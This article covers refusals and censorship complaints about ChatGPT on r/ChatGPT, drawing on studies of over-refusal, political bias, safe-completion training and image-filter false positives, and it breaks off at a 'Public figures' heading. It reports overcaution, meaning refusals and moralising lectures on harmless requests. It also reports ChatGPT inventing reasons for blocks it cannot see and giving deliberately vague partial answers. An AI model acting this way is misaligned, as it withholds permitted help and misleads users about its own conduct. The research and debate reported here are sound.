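# Refusals, censorship and content-policy debates among r/ChatGPT users

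## What r/ChatGPT is and how ChatGPT comes to refuse

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It answers questions, writes text and computer code, and makes pictures. It also refuses some requests, and users have argued since its first weeks about which ones it should refuse. Much of that argument takes place on r/ChatGPT, a discussion board, or "subreddit", on the website Reddit.

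OpenAI announced refusal as a feature when it launched ChatGPT. In the launch post, quoted in Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT*, it said the model could answer follow-up questions, admit its mistakes and "reject inappropriate requests". Users dispute what counts as "inappropriate".

The subreddit opened on 1 December 2022, one day after the chatbot, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which studies its posts from the beginning. OpenAI does not run it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hits subreddit with copyright claim for using ChapGPT logo* reported that the subreddit had 5.4 million members in 2024 and that its own description disclaimed any link with the company. The article covered a copyright complaint, made in OpenAI's name, about the moderators' use of the ChatGPT logo as the subreddit's profile picture. 404 Media broke the story in *OpenAI, Mass Scraper of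 Copyrighted Work, Claims Copyright Over Subreddit's Logo*. Members mocked OpenAI for guarding a logo after training its models on other people's writing. One moderator suspected that somebody else had sent the complaint, since Reddit does not check the sender. A day later, OpenAI gave the subreddit permission to keep the logo.

OpenAI's leaders read r/ChatGPT, or at least visit it. In 2024 the chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions there about the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. A longer "ask me anything" (AMA) session followed on 31 October 2024. The summary on OpenAI's forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), opens with plans for coming models. Altman returned in August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5. So a complaint on r/ChatGPT can reach the people who set the rules, although nothing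 obliges them to act on it.

### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, separate complete refusals from partial ones, in which the model voices an objection and then helps to some extent. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of program that produces ChatGPT's text.)

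A novelist might ask ChatGPT for a battle scene in which soldiers storm a fort at a river crossing, many of them die, and the narrator finds a brother among the dead. The scene harms nobody, but OpenAI's written usage rules, the model's training, or a content filter can still restrict it.

OpenAI's written rules set out how it wants its products to behave and what users may do with them. The rules on violence in fiction have been unsettled. In May 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wants to enable NSFW stuff* (2024) reported that OpenAI was looking into whether it could responsibly generate "not safe for work" material in age-appropriate settings. Altman then confirmed on Reddit that the company wanted to allow text erotica and gore for personal use "in most cases". A battle scene is not automatically gore, but it gets closer to gore as the novelist describes the wounds in more detail,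 and a general rule cannot define exactly where gore begins. A rule takes effect only when OpenAI trains a model to follow it or sets a filter to enforce it. If a refusal correctly applies a strict rule, the novelist's disagreement is with the rule rather than the software.

Training produces refusals less predictably. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of sample answers and adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. The model learns a general tendency to decline certain kinds of request and applies it to requests that never came up in training. The novelist's prompt mentions blades and killing, as do many prompts that the model should refuse, and the model may refuse it because of that resemblance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) calls this a generated refusal, because the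 model composes it. The model samples its words from a range of likely ones, so the same request can fail at one time and succeed at another. The novelist may also get a partial refusal, such as a battle scene with no visible bleeding.

A content filter is a separate program that checks the prompt, the output or both, and can block either one whatever the model would have said. A filter on the prompt can stop the novelist's request for a battle scene before the model writes anything, and a filter on the output can withhold the finished scene. The novelist then sees an error message or a stock sentence. Noels and colleagues call these error refusals and canned refusals, and they detect canned refusals by counting how often identical wording appears in answers to different prompts. When a filter blocks harmless text, such as this battle scene, the result is called a false positive.

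Outsiders have to infer all this from the replies. Noels and colleagues assume that identical wording points to a filter and varied wording to training, which is reasonable but can be wrong, because a model can also repeat itself. Their example of a canned refusal opens with "As an AI language model", a disclaimer that became a running joke among users. But Yadav and colleagues list "As an AI" among the formulas a model itself uses to reject a request. A screenshot of that phrase posted on r/ChatGPT shows that ChatGPT declined, but not which part of the system was responsible. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether OpenAI should retrain the model, loosen a filter or rewrite a rule.

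### Over-refusal and censorship

An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that is harmless or that the published rules allow. The battle scene would normally meet both criteria, but a request can meet one without the other. Reading the rules shows whether they allow a request, but deciding whether it is harmless takes judgement, and a user may judge differently from a company concerned about legal risk. Some of the longest quarrels about ChatGPT concern requests that users consider harmless but the rules forbid.

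Users on r/ChatGPT mostly say "censorship" instead of the technical term, and they mean any restriction they think unjustified. The novelist with half a battle scene would use the word that way. Some researchers reserve it for politics. Yadav and colleagues define censorship as the subset of refusals that a model gives because a subject is politically sensitive. To test for it, they assembled 3,600 prompts from censored tweets and from questions that touch on sensitive subjects in China and elsewhere. They then reduced each prompt to its topic and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about that topic. If the model refuses even this mild inquiry, they count the refusal as censorship. By that standard, refusing to write a battle at an invented river crossing is only an over-refusal, while refusing any question about soldiers who fired on protesters in a named capital might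 be censorship.

Noels and colleagues define censorship almost as broadly as the users do, as the deliberate restriction, modification or suppression of certain outputs. In practice they drop the word "deliberate", because outsiders usually can't establish a company's intentions. They also count silent omissions, which they call soft censorship. They examined 156,486 answers from 14 models to requests for information about political figures, and found refusals in 3.3% of them. That figure doesn't cover fiction, sex or medical advice, so refusals could still be common among novelists' requests.

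### How common the complaints are

Dai and colleagues collected posts from 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2025 and kept 137,154 of them, by 89,346 users. They used a program to find 128 recurring topics and a language model to name them. They set aside 42 topics, then asked the model whether each post fitted each of the remaining 86 and took the majority of three answers. From these results they tracked each topic's share of daily posts. A post can fall under several topics, so the shares can total more than 100%. They told the model to answer "no" when in doubt, which probably makes the shares somewhat low.

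To find trends, they fitted a straight line to each topic and tested whether it rose or fell by at least 10% over the period. With 86 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about four could pass by luck alone, so they also applied a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of tests. These are the topics closest to the disputes over refusals, with a few others for comparison:

| Topic | January 2023 | November 2025 | Trend |
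|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship or content policy restrictions | 5.9% | 5.4% | Not significant |
| Complaints about getting direct or unfiltered answers | 1.7% | 2.8% | Not significant |
| Sexual or other "not safe for work" content | 1.6% | 1.9% | Not significant |
| Offensive or inappropriate content | 0.1% | 0.5% | Significant rise |
| Perceived bias in ChatGPT's responses | 1.6% | 0.5% | Fall, not significant after correction |
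| Failing to follow user instructions | 1.5% | 4.2% | Rise, not significant after correction |
| Frustration or hatred about product updates | 2.4% | 7.8% | Rise, not significant after correction |
| Error messages and technical problems | 3.0% | 7.2% | Significant rise |
| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% | Significant rise |

At the end of the period, roughly one post in nineteen concerned censorship or content policy, about the same share as posts comparing prices and paid plans (5.5%). Complaints that ChatGPT would not answer directly were more frequent in the last month than in the first, and complaints about bias appeared to decline, but the statistical evidence is too weak to call either change a trend. Attempts to get round refusals were a popular subject in March 2023 but had almost vanished from the subreddit by November 2025.

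Most of the significant changes were in other topics. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6%, posts about education from 5.1% to 1.2%, and predictions about the technology's future from 5.6% to 1.7%. Ethical, legal and copyright concerns also fell, while hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), lost conversations and the memory feature took up a larger share of posts. Dai and colleagues interpret these shifts as what normally happens when people get used to a new technology. Talk of censorship did not decline as clearly, which is some evidence that it never depended on novelty.

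A straight line can miss changes in direction, however. Dai and colleagues also checked whether each line's slope changed at the dates of twelve OpenAI releases, and repeated the check on 100 random resamplings of the posts. The line for censorship was nearly flat and then turned upwards in all 100. The line for direct or unfiltered answers turned upwards in 76. Topics in this group often peak in early 2023 or around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so "no significant trend" here includes both early and late peaks.

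Another of their analyses grouped topics that appear in the same posts or rise and fall together. Censorship was grouped with creative writing, film, religion, perceived bias and American politics. Complaints about direct answers were grouped with hallucinations, ignored instructions and anger at updates. Users writing fiction seem to have a different complaint from users who find the new version evasive, even if both blame the filters.

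The sample leaves out posts that users deleted or that Reddit or the moderators removed, and posts about offensive material may plausibly be among those removed. The topics that Dai and colleagues set aside include 14 on images and video, so a complaint about a blocked picture counts only if it also fits a topic they kept. The labels record a post's subject but not its position, so posts defending OpenAI's content policy fall under the same heading as posts attacking it.

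The posters are not typical ChatGPT users, since Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated. But a small group of regulars does not dominate the forum. The median poster in the sample posted once, only 32 people posted more than 50 times, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters.

### The week of GPT-5

Complaints about other product changes can easily be mistaken for complaints about refusals, as the largest outburst in the data shows. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew its older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts as each account received the new one. Willison (2025) recorded at the time that users had no notice period. From 7 to 14 August, Dai and colleagues counted 4,898 posts, about 700 a day against a three-year average of 125. Of these, 1,332 posts (27.2%) fell under at least one of three complaint topics: frustration or hatred about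 a product version (598 posts), dissatisfaction with the removal of the older model GPT-4o and with the loss of control (552), and missing conversations (370). Pricing was the other topic in the top four, none of which concerned refusals or content policy.

Users raised similar complaints in Altman's question session on r/ChatGPT that week. Bort (2025), in *Sam Altman addresses 'bumpy' GPT-5 rollout*, described users pressing for the return of GPT-4o and saying that GPT-5 worked less well for them. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* called the longing for GPT-4o the session's biggest recurring theme. OpenAI responded within days by restoring the model for paying users. Altman later told reporters, according to Fortune (2025), "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout". Some of the people who complained that week may well have met more refusals than before, but it is an exaggeration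 to call the uproar a revolt against censorship.

Emotional attachment explains part of the number of complaints. At least 406 of the 1,332, or 30.5%, involved companionship, emotional support or grief over a lost model. Yet a working paper from OpenAI's economics team, which Dai and colleagues cite, put companionship and social-emotional matters at only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. People post about what is new to them or upsets them, and seldom about routine use. This also distorts the 5.4% figure for censorship, which measures how often people chose to post about it. The share of requests that ChatGPT refuses could be far lower, or could have halved since 2023, without changing that figure much.

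## The "As an AI language model" disclaimer and claims of political bias

In its first months, ChatGPT began many refusals with "As an AI language model", and users soon made a joke of the phrase. Know Your Meme's *As an AI Language Model* traces the joke to 22 February 2023, when a Twitter user posted a picture of a monster wearing a smiley face as a mask, with the start of the disclaimer printed over it. The picture presents ChatGPT's politeness as a disguise. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later cut ties with the company, reposted it that day, and his post received over 71,700 likes within a day.

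Jokes about the disclaimer on r/ChatGPT were mostly about how tedious it was. On 31 March 2023, a member hoped that GPT-5 would finally drop it, in a post that received over 1,200 upvotes. On 4 May, another member posted a cartoon in which ChatGPT wonders whether everyone knows that it is an AI language model, which received over 3,300 upvotes.

The phrase also showed that people had pasted ChatGPT's text without reading it. In April 2023 a Twitter user searched Amazon for the phrase and found it in product reviews and descriptions. In August another user found it in research papers on Google Scholar.

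### Three complaints in one joke

On 31 January 2023, an editor at AllSides, a website that rates the political leanings of news outlets, asked ChatGPT for a poem admiring Donald Trump. According to AllSides' *Biased AI?*, ChatGPT replied that, as an AI language model, it strove to be neutral, and that it was "not appropriate" to glorify people associated with divisive actions. It suggested poems that "celebrate unity, kindness, and positivity" instead. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* reports that when Fox News Digital made the same request, ChatGPT replied that it had no personal opinions.

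A user who gets one of these replies could object that ChatGPT did not write the poem, that it lectured them, and that it denied having opinions even though writing a poem on request doesn't require any. These complaints need different fixes. OpenAI could remove the stock phrase without making ChatGPT refuse less often, or it could make ChatGPT refuse less often but lecture more.

The phrase itself has almost gone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and used another model to label the wording of the refusals. For three OpenAI models, released between 2024 and 2026, they found:

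| Share of refusals that contain | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As an AI" or another mention of the model's role | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| An apology | 94% | 40% | 4% |
| A statement that the request is wrong | 4% | 55% | 61% |
| A suggestion of something morally better | 4% | 40% | 50% |
| An offer of other help | 4% | 52% | 85% |
| Other help, actually given | 7% | 66% | 39% |

One r/ChatGPT member hoped that GPT-5 would end the "As an AI language model" preface. The preface did disappear, but moral comment became far more common. GPT-4o mostly gave a one-line apology with no reason, whereas 87% of GPT-5.3's refusals were based on harm, illegality or ethics.

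The prompts included requests for help with violent crime and child abuse, and few people would mind if a model called those wrong. The figures don't show how often people get a lecture for a harmless request. Li and colleagues are more worried about suicide and self-harm, where around 40% of refusals across the 16 models still included a judgement of the request. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people who are suicidal or self-harming.

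### How people react to a refusal

Two experiments tested how people react to the wording of refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,840 ratings from 480 people in the United States, eight from each. In every exchange, participants read a neutral question, such as a request for classic jokes, and imagined asking it with either a harmless motive (compiling a light-hearted book) or a malicious one (finding jokes that would offend particular groups). GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Some participants saw refusals only when their motive was malicious, and the others only when it was harmless.

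They rated each reply on seven-point scales. A full answer scored about 5.5 for satisfaction. The table gives the change, in points, for each other kind of reply:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.63 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.10 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.77 |
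| Partial compliance (general information only) | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.94 |

Participants' satisfaction was near 2 out of 7 after a flat refusal and near 4 after partial compliance. The motive they imagined made almost no difference. They liked full answers best even when they were pretending to be malicious, so these ratings can help a company decide how to word a refusal, but not what to refuse.

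The scores may not reflect a drawback of partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues defined as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no statement that anything is missing. Participants saw one such reply and moved on, but a regular user who later discovered the gap might well call it censorship, and would have more reason to do so than after an open refusal.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models seldom choose partial compliance on their own. They tested six reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and several ranked partial compliance last among the refusal styles. Training with such reward models pushes a model towards the replies that people like least.

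Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, varied how many refusals people saw. Their 599 participants each read 18 questions with prepared answers. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals, and two groups saw four. In each pair of groups, one saw only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a close variant, while the other also saw a reason, either too little information or conflicting information. Half of the remaining answers were correct and half were invented.

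Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when refusals were rare, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when they were frequent, a difference that could be due to chance. In an exploratory measure after the session, participants who had read reasons were less negative about AI refusals in general, while the number of refusals had no significant main effect. However, the study compared only two refusals with four, and people with a strong dislike of uncertainty reacted worse to four.

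Participants also preferred invented answers to refusals, even though they rated the invented answers less accurate than the correct ones. A company that trained a model only on user satisfaction would teach it to guess rather than refuse.

Neither experiment isolated the effect of the "As an AI" preface or a moral lecture, so the complaint on r/ChatGPT remains partly untested. But giving reasons for a refusal helped in both, at least when refusals were rare. This suggests that extra words around a refusal are not annoying in themselves, and that their content probably matters more.

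### Safe completions

OpenAI has since changed how it trains refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the new method, which the company used for GPT-5. The model is trained to give a "safe completion", a reply that helps as much as is safe, rather than either complying fully or refusing.

They illustrate the problem with a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered it in full. When they reworded the question so that it sounded more suspicious, o3 refused, although both versions asked for the same facts. Its training had taught it to judge the request, so the phrasing decided the outcome. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. It works in four steps:

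1. OpenAI takes a prompt that touches on safety and attaches the written policy for its category, such as privacy or erotic content. A reasoning model consults the policy, writes out its reasoning and answers.
2. A second model checks the answers against the policy and discards unsafe ones.
3. OpenAI trains the new model on the answers that remain, with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the policy unprompted. It learns to answer directly, to give general guidance without operational detail, or to decline with a short reason and some alternatives.
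4. In reinforcement learning, the model writes fresh answers and other models score them for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product, *r* = *h* × *s*.

Because the scores are multiplied, a good score on one cannot make up for a zero on the other. In an invented example, a thorough but dangerous answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a total of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a total of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a total of 0.6, so training favors the general answer.

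Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a useful alternative. In its reply to the fireworks question, GPT-5 openly declined to give the figures, then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. That is more candid than the partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. Refusals used to depend on whether a prompt sought, or closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. They now depend on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable, but if users say they intend harm, the model should decline to give even harmless information.

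To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. They compared two versions of one model that differed only in safety training, and compared o3 with GPT-5. Safe-completion training made answers safer on "dual-use" prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on plainly malicious ones. The remaining failures were less severe. Helpfulness rose substantially, although the researchers scored it only on answers they had already graded safe.

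More than half of the prompts concerned wrongdoing, so the test is a better guide to how a model handles questions about chemistry or hacking than requests for a poem about a politician. It also doesn't settle the complaint about lectures. Rewarding well-reasoned refusals could encourage both the practical alternatives and the moral comments that Li and colleagues counted in GPT-5, but the OpenAI models they compared differ in too many other ways to show that this method caused either.

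### The Trump and Biden poems

The best-known evidence that ChatGPT was politically biased spread on Twitter, while perceived bias was a minor subject on r/ChatGPT at the time. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* reported on a tweet with 29 million views that showed ChatGPT declining to write a poem about Trump's positive attributes and then writing one about Joe Biden's. Musk called this "a serious concern". Altman answered that OpenAI was working to make the default settings more neutral and that this was "harder than it sounds".

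Other versions were already circulating, in which ChatGPT gave different reasons for refusing. *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) quotes it as declining to produce anything "partisan, biased or political in nature", and then calling Biden "a leader with a heart so true". In an exchange that Fox News reported, ChatGPT said it lacked the capacity for opinions or feelings about any specific person. It gave AllSides the moral objection to glorifying divisive people. Since ChatGPT gave three reasons for what looks like the same refusal, its explanations are poor evidence of how it works.

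Conservative critics suspected a deliberate rule. The commentator Alexander Zubatov told Semafor that some disclaimers looked "hard coded" and that somebody had a "thumb on the scale". Semafor's sources at OpenAI denied that any rule or training targeted Trump. Semafor suggested that the model may have learned to associate Trump's name with answers to avoid, because much of the writing about him online is inflammatory and the people who rated answers during training would have marked down inflammatory ones. This is plausible, since models trained to refuse some requests also refuse others that look similar. But it would explain the bias rather than disprove it, and users would still be unable to get the poem.

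### What a fair comparison needs

One pair of screenshots can't establish bias, because ChatGPT's answers vary at random. Suppose it refused 30% of requests for a poem about Trump and 30% of requests for a poem about Biden. A person who tried each name once would get a refusal for Trump and a poem for Biden 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7), and the reverse equally often. If thousands of people tried, hundreds would get each result, and mostly those whose result suited their argument would share it.

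But chance alone is a weak explanation for the poems. AllSides and Fox both got the split, and Snopes reported it in its own article on 31 January. Brookings' *The politics of AI* confirmed it in mid-April. On the invented odds above, four independent tries would all produce the split about once in 500 times. (Journalists who got both poems may not have reported it, so the true odds are somewhat less extreme.) The difference was probably real for that kind of request in those months. When Brookings tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem.

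Even a real difference in how ChatGPT treats Biden and Trump doesn't show that it prefers one party, because Biden was president and Trump was not, and they differ in many other ways. A fair test needs many politicians from each side, matched for office and prominence, with only the name changed in each prompt. It also needs several phrasings, a fresh conversation each time and enough repeats to measure random variation. The tester should choose the prompts before seeing any answers and report all the results. If judges compare the poems themselves, they should not know which prompt produced each one.

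Brookings' own test met some of these conditions. The researchers gave ChatGPT a political statement and its opposite in separate conversations, told it to answer "Support" or "Not support", and repeated each statement three times. They also checked that the order of each pair made no difference. ChatGPT consistently took left-leaning positions on several issues, including abortion rights, single-payer healthcare and a ban on selling semi-automatic weapons.

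On other issues, ChatGPT rejected both sides. For example, it supported neither the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy nor the statement that it would be bad policy. Anyone who tested only one of those statements would have formed a clear but mistaken idea of ChatGPT's politics. The researchers still concluded that many of the answers leaned clearly to the left, but they tested the models of spring 2023 on a small set of statements they had chosen themselves.

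### Refusals on political subjects

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system to track refusals over time. They asked each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. Because the pages are encyclopedic in tone, offensive phrasing is unlikely to explain a refusal. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

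GPT-5 declined 88% of the harmful prompts that Li and colleagues used, compared with 79% for the older GPT-4o. The tests are too different for a close comparison, but the pattern is what OpenAI would want, with fewer refusals of harmless text and more of harmful requests.

GPT-4.1 refused pages about American political figures more than any other category. Within that category, pages related to Biden drew the most refusals, followed by those on Trump and then Kamala Harris. This counts against the simple claim that OpenAI's models favor Democrats over Republicans. It isn't good evidence of the opposite bias either, because nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. Dai, Lurie and colleagues doubted that explanation, since GPT-4.1 had repeated more than 380 longer articles in full, but they could not rule it out. The refused requests were also to repeat articles, which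 is different from asking the model to praise a politician.

The audit also measured random variation in refusals. GPT-4.1 had never refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" in the regular checks, but it refused 75 times when the researchers ran that prompt 100 times. Over 100 tries each, it refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. A single try can therefore miss a refusal that occurs most of the time.

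Some refusal rates rose suddenly without any announcement from OpenAI. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's image in the world climbed from 20% to 60% in the second half of August 2025, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two pages about abortion, citing medical detail, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills. Dai, Lurie and colleagues say a link to the news is possible but speculative. Because only two pages were involved, coincidence is at least as likely.

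### Slant without a refusal

Critics of ChatGPT can fairly object that all these counts miss some bias, because a model can answer every question and still lean to one side. In 2023, Brookings researchers asked ChatGPT whether Biden was a good president and, separately, whether Trump had been one. Both answers began by professing neutrality, and an audit of refusals would score them as equal, but ChatGPT went on to list some of Biden's "notable accomplishments" and gave no such list for Trump.

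Brookings suspected that the human raters whose judgements shape the model were a source of political bias. Altman did too, and said in a podcast that raters' bias was the kind he was "most nervous about". Raters who reward an answer for sounding balanced pass on their own sense of where the political middle lies, which affects the choice of facts and adjectives even in answers that would not trigger a filter.

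Noels and colleagues measured one part of this, soft censorship, which means leaving facts out of an answer. For each political figure, they recorded which crimes, rights abuses or achievements each model mentioned. If enough of the models mentioned something, they counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. An account of Stalin that didn't mention accusations of genocide would be an example. Models that refused a lot seldom also omitted a lot, so a low refusal rate doesn't guarantee a full answer. But because the standard is what the models themselves mention, the method would miss omissions caused by a political lean that most models share, as ChatGPT's conservative critics suspect they do.

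## Blocked images and fiction

Dai and colleagues found that talk of censorship on r/ChatGPT often goes together with talk of creative writing and film. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined complaints about restrictions on creative work such as stories and pictures. In October 2024 they searched seven subreddits, including r/ChatGPT, for 16 words such as "censor", "flag" and "guardrail", and found 5,185 posts. They checked these by hand and kept the 1,123 posts about such restrictions, which had 33,465 comments. At least two researchers then labelled the complaints in each of 130 randomly chosen posts, which had 3,839 comments.

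The posts are about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney, Perplexity and the image generator in Microsoft's Copilot. At the time, ChatGPT and Copilot both used OpenAI's DALL-E to make images. r/ChatGPT supplied 335 of the relevant posts and 38 of the labelled ones, more than any other subreddit. Most quotations are identified by tool but not by subreddit, so some complaints about ChatGPT's images may come from r/dalle2 or r/dalle.

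For each problem, Gao and colleagues count the tools whose users described it. This shows how widespread a problem is across products, but not how often it happens. Only one labelled post came from the Perplexity subreddit, so a count of five out of six tools may just mean that one tool had too few posts.

### What users reported

Users of five of the six tools described false positives. One person who wanted a portrait from ChatGPT's DALL-E reported that it banned the word "headshot", presumably because the word can also mean a gunshot. Another, on r/ChatGPT, had trouble getting a picture of two characters touching foreheads "in a display of tenderness and affection". A former user of ChatGPT's DALL-E received so many warnings "for nothing" that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using it, and counts of blocked requests don't include the pictures that such users never request.

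Users also reported inconsistency in five tools. One Copilot user could not get a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman but could get one of Nightwing marrying Starfire, two other comic-book heroes. A ChatGPT user suspected that the system was stricter with their friends who kept trying to break it. Chance is a simpler explanation for many of these cases. An image generator draws a different picture each time, so a filter that checks the finished picture can pass one attempt and block the next.

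Gao and colleagues found only one complaint common to all six tools, that filters ignore artistic context. A ChatGPT user pointed out that a story set in medieval times "will probably contain fighting and violence". An r/ChatGPT member lost a set of generated articles after mentioning an adult book on sexuality and gender studies in the prompt. Others objected that tools blocked scenes acceptable on network television. But a filter processes a single request, without the finished programme that a broadcaster can judge, and can't check what the user will do with the result.

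One r/ChatGPT member complained that whenever anything bad happened to the hero of a fight scene, ChatGPT had him recover at once, defeat the villain and become a role model to everyone. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's training rather than to a filter.

Users of three tools said the rules were too vague. None of the image generators that blocked particular words published a list of them. One user of ChatGPT's DALL-E asked how anybody could know the forbidden words when each mistake counted towards a hidden "ban" total. A ChatGPT user described rewriting a message ten times to find the offending word, which used up much of their message limit. A public list would help these users, though it would also tell malicious users which words to avoid.

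People complained about appeals for three tools. One person OpenAI banned over DALL-E prompts waited five months to get the account back. In a separate review of 14 AI tools' policies, Gao and colleagues found that only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts. Most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked prompts or pictures.

In the same posts, users of all six tools also gave examples of filters blocking plainly malicious requests, such as those for pornography, scams or hate speech, and users of three tools were grateful. After ChatGPT's DALL-E blocked a pornographic request, one commenter was "really glad this sort of thing wasn't available in my teens". These examples don't show how many malicious requests succeed, because a search for words like "block" and "refuse" finds people whom a filter stopped, and someone who has obtained a forbidden picture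 has little reason to post about it.

### Why ChatGPT invents reasons for a block

Five tools gave unclear explanations. A user of ChatGPT's DALL-E asked for four pencil sketches of foxes and received three. When the user asked about the missing one, ChatGPT said it didn't know why the system had censored it, which was probably the most accurate answer available. Another user warned that ChatGPT usually "will just make up something based on the prompt".

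The reason lies in how OpenAI divides the work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a document on the risks and safeguards of the image generator that followed DALL-E 3, describes three points at which a request can fail:

1. The chat model reads the request and can decline to start the image generator.
2. If it does start the generator, separate classifiers check the prompt and can block it.
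3. Once a picture exists, further classifiers and a second model, trained on OpenAI's content policies, check it and can withhold it.

In the second and third cases, a different program makes the decision. If that program reports only that it blocked something, the chat model has no record of the reason. It can still produce a fluent answer when a user asks, because it writes whatever is likely to follow in the conversation. If the prompt mentions a sword, the explanation will tend to be about violence, even if the filter blocked the finished picture because something in it looked like bare skin.

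A thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI’s Image Generation Is Becoming Useless*, shows how little ChatGPT can help when an image request is blocked. A user asked for an adorable kitten in the style of the comics artist Frank Miller. ChatGPT said the request broke its content policies but didn't say which one. It then reworded the prompt, removing Miller's name but keeping the description of his style, and offered to try again. The new version failed too, and ChatGPT suggested a third. OpenAI's rule against imitating living artists may explain both blocks, but ChatGPT didn't mention it.

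Gao and colleagues recommend that companies tell users at which stage a request failed and which rule it may have broken. Experiments on the wording of refusals suggest that people would welcome a reason, but that reason would have to come from the program that made the decision.

### How most blocks can be mistakes

Even when a filter is accurate, most of the requests it blocks can be harmless. Suppose users send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and the filter blocks 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest. It would block 95 malicious requests and 999 harmless ones.

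- Malicious requests blocked: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless requests blocked: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- Share of blocks that are mistakes: 999 ÷ (999 + 95) ≈ 91%

The company can truthfully report that its filter stops 95% of malicious requests and passes 99% of harmless ones, even if users are right that about nine in ten blocks are mistakes. Most blocks are mistakes because harmless requests are so much more common than malicious ones. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were malicious, the filter would block 950 of them and 990 harmless ones, so only about half of the blocks would be mistakes.

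False positives also add up for each user. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and the errors are independent, someone who makes 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice the errors are not independent, and someone illustrating a war novel will be wrongly blocked far more often than someone designing birthday cards.

For its March 2025 image generator, OpenAI measured how often the system avoided producing forbidden pictures and how often it refused requests that the rules allowed. The tests used prompts from red-teamers (people who try to defeat the safeguards), prompts a model generated for the same purpose, and prompts meant to resemble ordinary use. The table compares the filters alone with the filters plus the chat model's own refusals.

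| Prompts | Safe outcome, filters alone | Safe outcome, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters alone | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | 96.9% | 97.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic use | 92.9% | 93.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Red-teamers, violent, abusive or hateful images only | 91.4% | 95.2% | 8.3% | 20.5% |

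Over-refusal was rare in realistic use but common near the edge of the rules, where horror artists and crime writers often work. On the red-teamers' prompts, more than half of the over-refusals appeared only when the chat model could also refuse, so the refusals users blame on "the filter" may often come from the model's training. Adding the chat model's refusals improved safety on those prompts by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse the forbidden image is than a wrongful refusal, and a sexual image of a child is far worse than an overly bloody cartoon.

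OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the filters caught 658 of 685 rule-breaking pictures in the standard mode, or 96%, close to the invented filter's 95%. Neither that card nor the one for Images 2.5 gives an over-refusal rate. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products, so even one wrongful block for every thousand images would mean 4 million a week.

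### Public figures

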